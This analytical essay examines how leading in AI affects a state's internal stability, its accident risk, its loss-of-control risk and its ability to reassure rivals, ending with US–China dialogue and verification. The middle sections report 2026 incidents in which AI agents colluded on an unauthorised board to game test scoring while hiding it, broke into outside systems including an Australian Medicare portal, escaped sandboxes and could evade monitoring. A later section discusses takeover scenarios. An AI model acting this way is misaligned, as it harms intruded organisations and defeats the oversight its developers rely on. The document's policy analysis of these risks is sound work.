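Even if the argument is correct, the result would be a slow loss of political influence more than disorder. Several Gulf monarchies have been calm for decades. In a democracy, the loss would count as internal instability if the government stopped holding fair elections or obeying the courts. In China, AI income might strengthen the existing order by making the party less dependent on workers and private business.

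### Which of these strains come from the lead?

A country that is behind in AI would face many of the same troubles. A Danish insurer can replace its clerks with an American model, just as an American insurer can, but Denmark would have no AI profits to compensate them with. The leading state may therefore be better off than the others on jobs. A lagging country that rented its military AI from abroad would also have a worse version of the Pentagon's problem, because the supplier would be outside its laws.

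Data centres are more closely tied to the lead, because a state that wants to stay ahead needs a lot of computing power and has security reasons to keep it at home. Days after the elections, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. Such penalties would put more data centres in communities that do not want them. The oil-state argument also applies most strongly to the leading state, which would earn the largest profits from selling AI to everyone else.

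Racing adds to these strains by making compromise harder. A government that fears losing to China has a reason to overrule local objections, resist a slowdown and treat a company's limits on military use as a threat. The same fear can also lead people to side with the company, as when the former officials defended Anthropic partly because the United States was competing with China.

So far the American struggle has remained ordinary politics. Anthropic went to court, voters changed Congress, and states passed or rejected laws. The incoming Democratic majority has promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. These investigations may be bitter, but they are part of Congress's work. The losers in these disputes have mostly been willing to wait and try again at the next hearing or election.

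That could change if AI came to look decisive. A president who believed that a six-month delay would let China dominate the world might seize a laboratory even after a court had forbidden it. A company that believed the government was about to misuse a superintelligence might disable the system, even during a war. Either act would go beyond ordinary politics into internal instability. Each side would have more reason to act first if it thought that whoever controlled the AI next year would never have to give it up.

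## Does being ahead expose a state to accidents with its own AI?

In the summer of 2026, American developers discovered that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers without any person telling them to. These break-ins cast doubt on an assumption that governments and companies share when they fight over who controls an AI, namely that somebody can control it.

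### Why the leader meets new failures first

The leading country runs each new kind of system first, so it cannot learn from others' mistakes. Suppose a dangerous behaviour appears only in models above a certain level of ability, and a rival reaches that level seven months after the leader. If the leader finds the problem and publishes it within two months, the rival has at least five months to prepare for a problem that the leader faced without warning.

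Tests give less protection than they seem to. Testers can check only for behaviour they have thought of. Rendall and colleagues also note that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Testing can also be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into computers, a company has to let it try, and if the barriers around the test are weak, the model may break into computers outside the test.

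Companies also have reasons to release models before they understand how those models fail. They earn little from a lead until they release the model, and rivals are catching up. Martin points out that AI shares fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development.

A lead could become a disadvantage if accidents are costly enough. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex systems combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents are unavoidable. Jackson argues that a country's long-run success depends on its gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose AI adds 8 per cent a year to the leader's economy but accidents reduce that by 2 percentage points, while a better-prepared rival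 gains 7.5 per cent and loses 0.5 points. If the two economies started at the same size, the rival's would be about a fifth larger after 20 years. Nobody knows how large the real costs will be, and the leader might use its better AI to prevent accidents.

### What happened in 2026

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. Four days later OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing on computer security. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought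 they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Martin describes the episode more harshly, as agents organising themselves to cheat while hiding what they did.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had broken into three real organisations during security tests that it had set up wrongly. The incidents went back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September Reuters reported a fourth incident.

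In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

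At the end of September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of the repair work. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it relies on in practice, but that they had not verified this.

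These accidents all happened while companies were training or testing their models, so an AI can harm a leading state before the state decides to use it. They are weaker evidence that leaders have more accidents than followers, because a developer that never searched its records would have few accidents to report.

### The Medicare break-in

One accident involved a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme,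 and took public and non-public data.

OpenAI had found the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email and three months after the break-in itself.

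OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the delay, which he called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He phoned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to say Australia was extremely concerned, and Altman admitted problems with the company's procedures (Știrile ProTV, *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC).

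On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it was better to warn victims early, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in on its own. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

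In November Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from an official review that remains mostly secret. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator that could fine AI companies and a possible new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Albanese also promised compulsory incident reporting, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the recommendation was only that the government "consider" it. The legislation will not reach parliament until 2027.

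None of the 2026 incidents was an international crisis, because none made the use of force between states more likely. Australia is an American ally, and Albanese treated the break-in as a company's misconduct and called its direct effects minor. The break-in still weakened America's lead a little, because American companies will probably face stricter rules in Australia, where they were already in dispute with the government over copyright, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

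### If the victim had been a rival's military

Suppose the agent had behaved the same way on the same task, but had broken into a portal belonging to the Chinese armed forces. A military network would probably have better monitoring than a public statistics site, so Chinese officers might notice within hours. If Beijing complained that week, American officials would truthfully reply that they knew nothing about it. OpenAI would not know either, if it took as long to discover the breach as it did in the Medicare case. The denial would then look like a lie when the company found the records nearly two months later.

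Investigators might trace the attack to an American company's computers fairly easily, but they would still not know who had ordered it. Since American AI companies work for the Pentagon, Beijing would be slow to believe that one of them had acted without the government.

Intent would be harder to judge. Investigators would look at what the intruder took, whether it left anything behind and whether it had tried similar targets. The Medicare agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a file list and created a small test file on the server. On a health statistics site this seems harmless, but on a military network it would look like preparation for an attack. The best evidence of an accident would be OpenAI's record of the agent's task. But Beijing would have to trust documents from the accused, and OpenAI might not want to share details of an unreleased model.

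Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that such an intrusion is an accident. They then learn that the intruder was clumsy, which they would expect in 80 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of spying operations. Their estimate of the chance of an accident should rise to about 31 per cent. They would still consider deliberate spying more than twice as likely, even though the new evidence favoured an accident. Spies might also start to imitate clumsy AI agents, because a rogue AI is now a believable excuse.

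Even so, the most likely result would be a protest and tighter security. Great powers constantly break into one another's networks and do not go to war over it. The danger would be much greater if the agent had reached a system connected with nuclear weapons, or if something had stopped working. It would also be greater if Chinese leaders already thought an American lead was about to become decisive, because they might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming attack.

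A state would also need to discover an accident quickly enough to explain it to its rival. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy could explain the error quickly because the air force knew that its pilot was missing. An AI company might not know that its agent had strayed. Even the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would help only if the company found out in time.

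### Could racing end in a loss of control?

People were able to stop the agents of 2026, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear that a race could produce an AI that nobody can stop.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a model may acquire aims its developers never intended, because they reward it for behaving as they want without knowing why it behaves that way. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without the risk of being switched off, so the model may seek both. It may also behave well until it is too powerful to correct. A superintelligent AI could then copy itself across the internet or persuade people to help it. It could also end up working for the leading state's enemies. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it might send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate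 the world.

Racing makes this more likely, they argue, because building powerful AI is quicker without making it safe. A race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to share what they learn. Suppose disaster requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The total risk is then about 6 per cent. If racing raises each chance to 60 per cent, the total roughly doubles, to about 13 per cent.

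The number of developers also matters, because the least cautious one may decide the outcome. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent. Governments may not restrain these companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

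The argument could fail, for example if developers learn to give AI the aims they intend or detect bad ones in time. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043, so many took the danger seriously but most put the odds lower.

The incidents of 2026 support the early part of the argument much better than the later part. They showed that agents would break rules to complete a task, and that hundreds could cooperate without permission. But the Medicare agent was looking for medical statistics, as its task required, and nothing OpenAI reported suggests that it sought power for any further purpose. Rendall and colleagues would reply that weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, and that people can stop a dangerous AI only before it becomes superintelligent.

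A state could also lose control gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition might push people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that each do what their users want, until people can no longer regain control of those decisions. The leading state might hand over the most, since it would have the most capable systems.

Racing to stay narrowly ahead therefore probably makes a loss of control more likely. A large and secure lead might make it less likely.

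### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead to work on safety. If the country were seven months ahead and needed four months to make a new system safe, it could do so and still be three months ahead. With a lead of two months, the same delay would put it behind.

Some theory supports Aschenbrenner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can go faster by neglecting safety. In the model, a team that is far ahead in ability can take more precautions and still win, but adding teams can increase the danger. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner because a country's lead does not belong to any one company. America may be seven months ahead of China while OpenAI is only weeks ahead of Anthropic, so a company that stopped for four months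 would lose its place to an American competitor. The national lead gives companies time for precautions only if the government or an agreement among them makes them all slow down, and neither had done so by December 2026.

Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either pressure China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it. Washington would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead time well, and they doubt that the Trump administration does. A state that stays ahead only by racing also cannot slow down for safety without losing its lead.

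Supporters of racing also reply that safety researchers may need the most advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reply before arguing against it. It is a fair reason to keep building better models but a weaker reason to race, because a company under pressure may use each new model to build the next one before its researchers have finished studying it.

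Developers' behaviour in 2026 only partly supports the case for a lead. OpenAI stopped training and shelved a model, and the September pause lasted 11 days, about a twentieth of a seven-month lead. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay the company's plans to go public. An American developer can therefore exercise some caution without losing the country's lead.

But the companies stopped only after accidents, and mostly for days or weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about three weeks after learning of the Medicare break-in and a week before telling Australia. Its earlier record is also discouraging. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following year, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. In October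 2026, though, Kwon said OpenAI was using a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment, meaning how well models do what people intend, a substantial increase.

China might find it easier to slow down for safety if it were ahead, because the Communist Party could order all its companies to do so at once. China would also find it easier to hide an accident, and foreign governments would have little chance of questioning a Chinese executive in public as Australia questioned Kwon. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence now. If they are right, the United States has more time for caution than supporters of racing believe.

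## Can a leading state reassure others and keep its advantage?

An AI lead can cause rivals to attack, arm or look for allies because they fear how the leading state will use it. If that state could convince them that it would never use its AI to destroy or subjugate them, it might avoid much of the danger and still keep the AI. Patell and Guest call this policy restraint and examine how the United States could make it believable. The United States would give up only the option of threatening another country's survival, and would not have to slow down or share its models. They think that option is worth less to Americans than avoiding a war with a major power. There is a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this somewhat reduced its chances of winning a nuclear war.

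### Four ways to pay for a promise

A promise that costs nothing is weak evidence, because a state that planned to dominate others would make it too. Scholars of international relations therefore study costly signals, which are actions that a state would pay for. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds by when the state pays and whether its later behaviour changes the bill:

- Tying hands. The state pays only if it breaks its promise. A president might vow in public to respect every country's sovereignty when using AI, and lose support at home and abroad if he did not.
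- Sunk costs. The state pays now, whatever it does later. It might spend heavily on research into making AI obey rules about sovereignty.
- Instalment costs. The state goes on paying in future, whatever it does. It might commit itself to fund a large team of auditors for its military AI for 20 years.
- Reducible costs. The state pays now but recovers the money if it keeps its promise. It might deposit valuable AI chips with a neutral country.

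Suppose the leading state would lose 10 in a war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 110 because it would also dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive government can therefore match any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained one would accept, so rivals learn nothing from seeing the state bear it.

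Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they change what an aggressive government will want to do later. Even a government that values domination at 100 will keep its promise if it would lose 120 by breaking it. Rivals can then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government they face. If the loss is only 60, the aggressive government will break the promise.

Ordinary political penalties are probably too small to make a leading state keep its promises. American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state that dominated them might not need their cooperation.

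Congress could increase the penalty by demanding a say before any first strike, meaning a nuclear or non-nuclear attack intended to prevent retaliation. Wording like that of a bill introduced in 2014 could miss an AI-run attack, which might take an afternoon and involve no soldiers. The bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. The law on covert action has a similar gap, because it lets a president tell only a few congressional leaders about an operation in "extraordinary circumstances".

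The United States could deposit chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival's sovereignty, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the penalty would not depend on anyone's outrage. Because the United States could keep using the chips, it could leave them abroad indefinitely, whereas a deposit with a return date would restrain it only until that date. An aggressive American government might try to take the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

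### A stronger state with different leaders

As the leading state grows stronger, a deposit may become too small to restrain it, which is the "power shift" problem again. Suppose the United States deposits a tenth of its computing power abroad. If its computing power at home then grows tenfold while the deposit stays the same, the deposit will be only about 1 per cent of the total, and losing it would hardly matter. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.

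The "type shift" problem, that leaders or their aims may change, applies even to a president whom rivals trust today. Nobody has ever held the power that a decisive AI lead would give, and a record of moderation in ordinary politics may not predict how a person would use it. Regular diplomacy helps a little by giving rivals fresh evidence of what American leaders want, but assurances are easy to give insincerely, and rivals have too much at stake to rely on them.

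Patell and Guest write only about the United States. If China were ahead, its leaders would probably change less often, but no independent court, legislature or press could punish a leader for breaking a promise. A Chinese deposit of chips abroad would be as believable as an American one, but a Chinese law limiting the leader's use of AI would be much less believable, because the party that passed it could ignore it.

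### Making domination impossible

A state could avoid both problems by removing its own ability to threaten a rival's survival, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it might build only AI that cannot design weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power, or that refuses to do so even when its own government orders it.

Nobody knows how to build such a guarantee. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse. An AI that helps with ordinary science might invent something dangerous even if nobody asked it to design a weapon. It might also help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. A state could try to make each system pass the guarantee on to the next, but that would make it harder to correct an AI that had learned the wrong aims.

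A state could also build the limits into its weapons. Patell and Guest discuss the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon must recognise real attacks, though its owner might fake one to unlock it and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. A weapon that switches off outside a permitted area is easier to design, because it only needs to detect its location. Either kind would reassure rivals only if the state had few weapons without such limits.

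A state could also arrange to punish itself automatically, for example with a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres if sensors detect that it has launched a first strike. But an enemy could disable the state's defences by forging the signal. Patell and Guest consider such mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

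These measures look hopeless if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to abuse it, but real rivals are much less certain. After an American breakthrough, the leaders of the rival described earlier put the risk of national ruin at almost 11 per cent (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4). If they think ruin would be ten times as bad as a war now, and that a war would prevent it, they will attack when the risk exceeds 10 per cent.

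The United States could prevent this attack by reducing the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 40 to 35 per cent, which would bring the overall risk down to about 9.5 per cent. If the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to reduce that estimate to below 10 per cent. Several weak measures might therefore be enough only if the rival is uncertain. If the rival expects to catch up, a promise has to hold only until then.

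But reassurance can remove some of this helpful doubt. If the Pentagon announced strict limits on AI-designed weapons, foreign officials might infer that it would soon have some. In the example, if the announcement also raised their estimate of the chance that a decisive advantage is possible from 30 to 40 per cent, the risk would rise to almost 13 per cent and the rival would attack. A state should therefore make such commitments routinely and before any breakthrough, so that rivals are less likely to read them as a sign of one.

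### America after 1945

The United States had another kind of overwhelming lead in 1945, when it produced roughly half of the world's manufactured goods. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a state this strong can dominate the others, abandon them, or bind itself to them through institutions. Binding can give the leading state an international order that suits it and may outlast its superiority, while giving weaker states limits on the leading state's power and some influence over its decisions.

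The United States helped found the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where it had the most votes but not a majority. Under the Marshall Plan it gave Western Europe about $13 billion and asked the recipients to work out together how to use it. Through NATO it put American troops in Europe under a shared command, which made it harder to abandon its allies quietly. Ikenberry also emphasises that American politics was open, so allied governments could follow its debates and lobby in Washington. None of the main Western European states formed an alliance against the United States, although it was far stronger than any of them.

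They also had a common enemy, and fear of the Soviet Union might explain their cooperation without the institutions. The agreement on the Fund and the Bank dates from 1944, before the Cold War, but the Marshall Plan and NATO came after relations with Moscow had broken down. Congress never approved a proposed International Trade Organization, although the American government had signed its charter in 1948. Ikenberry replies that the Western institutions survived the Soviet collapse and that NATO grew. This is good evidence that fear was not the only thing holding them together, though many of the new members joined because they still feared Russia.

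The institutions also did not bind the United States very tightly. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies, although this exchange was a central part of the monetary system. President Trump's tariff threats over Greenland in 2026 are a plainer case of type shift, since few of the Europeans who signed the NATO treaty can have imagined them.

A more basic difficulty is that these institutions reassured friends rather than rivals. The Soviet Union took part in the 1944 conference but never joined the Fund or the Bank. In 1947 it refused Marshall aid and made its satellites refuse too, much as it had rejected the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The record suggests that an American AI leader could keep its allies from combining against it by giving them a say in decisions and reliable access to its models, but that the same approach would be much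 less likely to reassure China.

### What other strategies ask of the leader

Some strategies for avoiding war do not depend on rivals believing a promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand attack and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The name recalls nuclear forces that can "ride out" an attack and still respond. The strategy would not limit the pace of AI, so the leading state would keep its lead, but it would have to pay for these measures and give up the hope that finishing first will make it safe.

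Protecting data centres would make an attack on them less useful without making rivals less afraid. Building a data centre to survive bombing threatens nobody, but adding new missile defences would bring back the security dilemma.

Mazarr's plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", asks more of a leading state. It includes a mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, which would require a state that is ahead to give up the option of stopping a rival from catching up. He also wants the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it means to subjugate others. The United States would keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, but his stated aim is for it to stay "even", and a government that wants a decisive advantage would reject that aim.

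Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He would combine promises with better intelligence about each other's progress and joint work on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. But if one state suddenly leapt ahead, these measures would do little to calm a rival that feared for its nuclear forces.

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests a faster and more open race to shorten the years of confusion before AGI. The leader could keep its speed but would lose its secrecy, and rivals could use what they learned to catch up.

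Speed helps only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. Suppose a six-year period of confusion carries a 2 per cent risk of war each year, or about 11 per cent in total. Cutting the period to two years reduces the total only if the annual risk stays below about 6 per cent. Miles Brundage's warning about cutting corners is a reason to doubt that the risk would stay that low. The collection's editors add that competition may make openness less likely even after AGI arrives. The case for openness is therefore stronger than the case for speed, and a state could adopt one without the other.

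### The US–China dialogue

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced little that would count as a costly signal. American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In November 2024 the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

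The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the US calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI.

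According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would reveal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. In the autumn, the American task force on AI was still considering compulsory reporting.

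In November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He said they were still establishing the channel between them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November Washington restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where, Bessent said, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also called for American laboratories to keep their lead over China.

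This agreement did not appear in any written statement after the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi did say publicly that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. But neither government had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) published *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. At the start of December, the two countries had a dialogue, plans for a channel and an unwritten principle. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

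The channel could still help after an accident like the Medicare break-in, if the company found the problem quickly. A promise of human control might reduce the risk of a war that no leader chose. Neither would do much to ease the fear of a decisive lead, because a human could still order a disarming strike. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what relations between the two countries allow.

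### What could a rival check?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors can find a uranium plant and learn what it is for, but the same AI system may run a factory or plan an air campaign, and inspections thorough enough to tell which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on different hardware. Only companies that followed the rules could sell to governments.

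Patell and Guest point out that even then, a rival would need to know that the systems it could inspect were harmless and that no others existed. Watching large data centres might help find hidden projects, but it would not show whether someone had retrained an approved model after the inspectors left.

The measures that are easiest to check are not always those that make the leading state safer at home:

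| Measure | What a rival could check | Effect inside the leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Chips deposited abroad | That the chips are there, but not that they are a large enough share | Small, though the host gains influence |
| A law requiring the legislature's consent to a first strike | The law's text, but not secret operations | More people could stop a small group |
| AI that refuses to attack other states' sovereignty | Very little without deep access to every model | Useful if it also refuses illegal orders at home |
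| Weapons that switch off abroad | The weapons it can inspect, but not hidden replacements | None, since they still work at home |
| Hardened and dispersed data centres | Much of the construction, by satellite | Less exposure to sabotage, but more secrecy if the sites are hidden |
| Compulsory incident reports | Whatever the government shares | Officials learn of accidents sooner |

Weapons that switch off abroad could reassure rivals while leaving the leading state's own citizens at risk. A drone that cannot leave American airspace is no danger to Beijing, but a president could still send it against a crowd in Chicago. Placing chips abroad would be a better way to reassure rivals, but Trump has threatened to penalise companies that build data centres overseas.

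Legal limits on who can use military AI would do the most both to reassure other states and to preserve the lead. Congress could require the Pentagon to disclose AI weapons programmes to more than a few members of Congress, and require several officials to approve any change to the rules that the AI follows. A rival could read these laws and watch whether Congress enforced them in public disputes. A determined government could still cheat, but it would need more people to take part, and any of them might refuse or talk. China could offer its rivals equivalent reassurance only if the Communist Party let people outside the leader's control see and veto what he did with AI.
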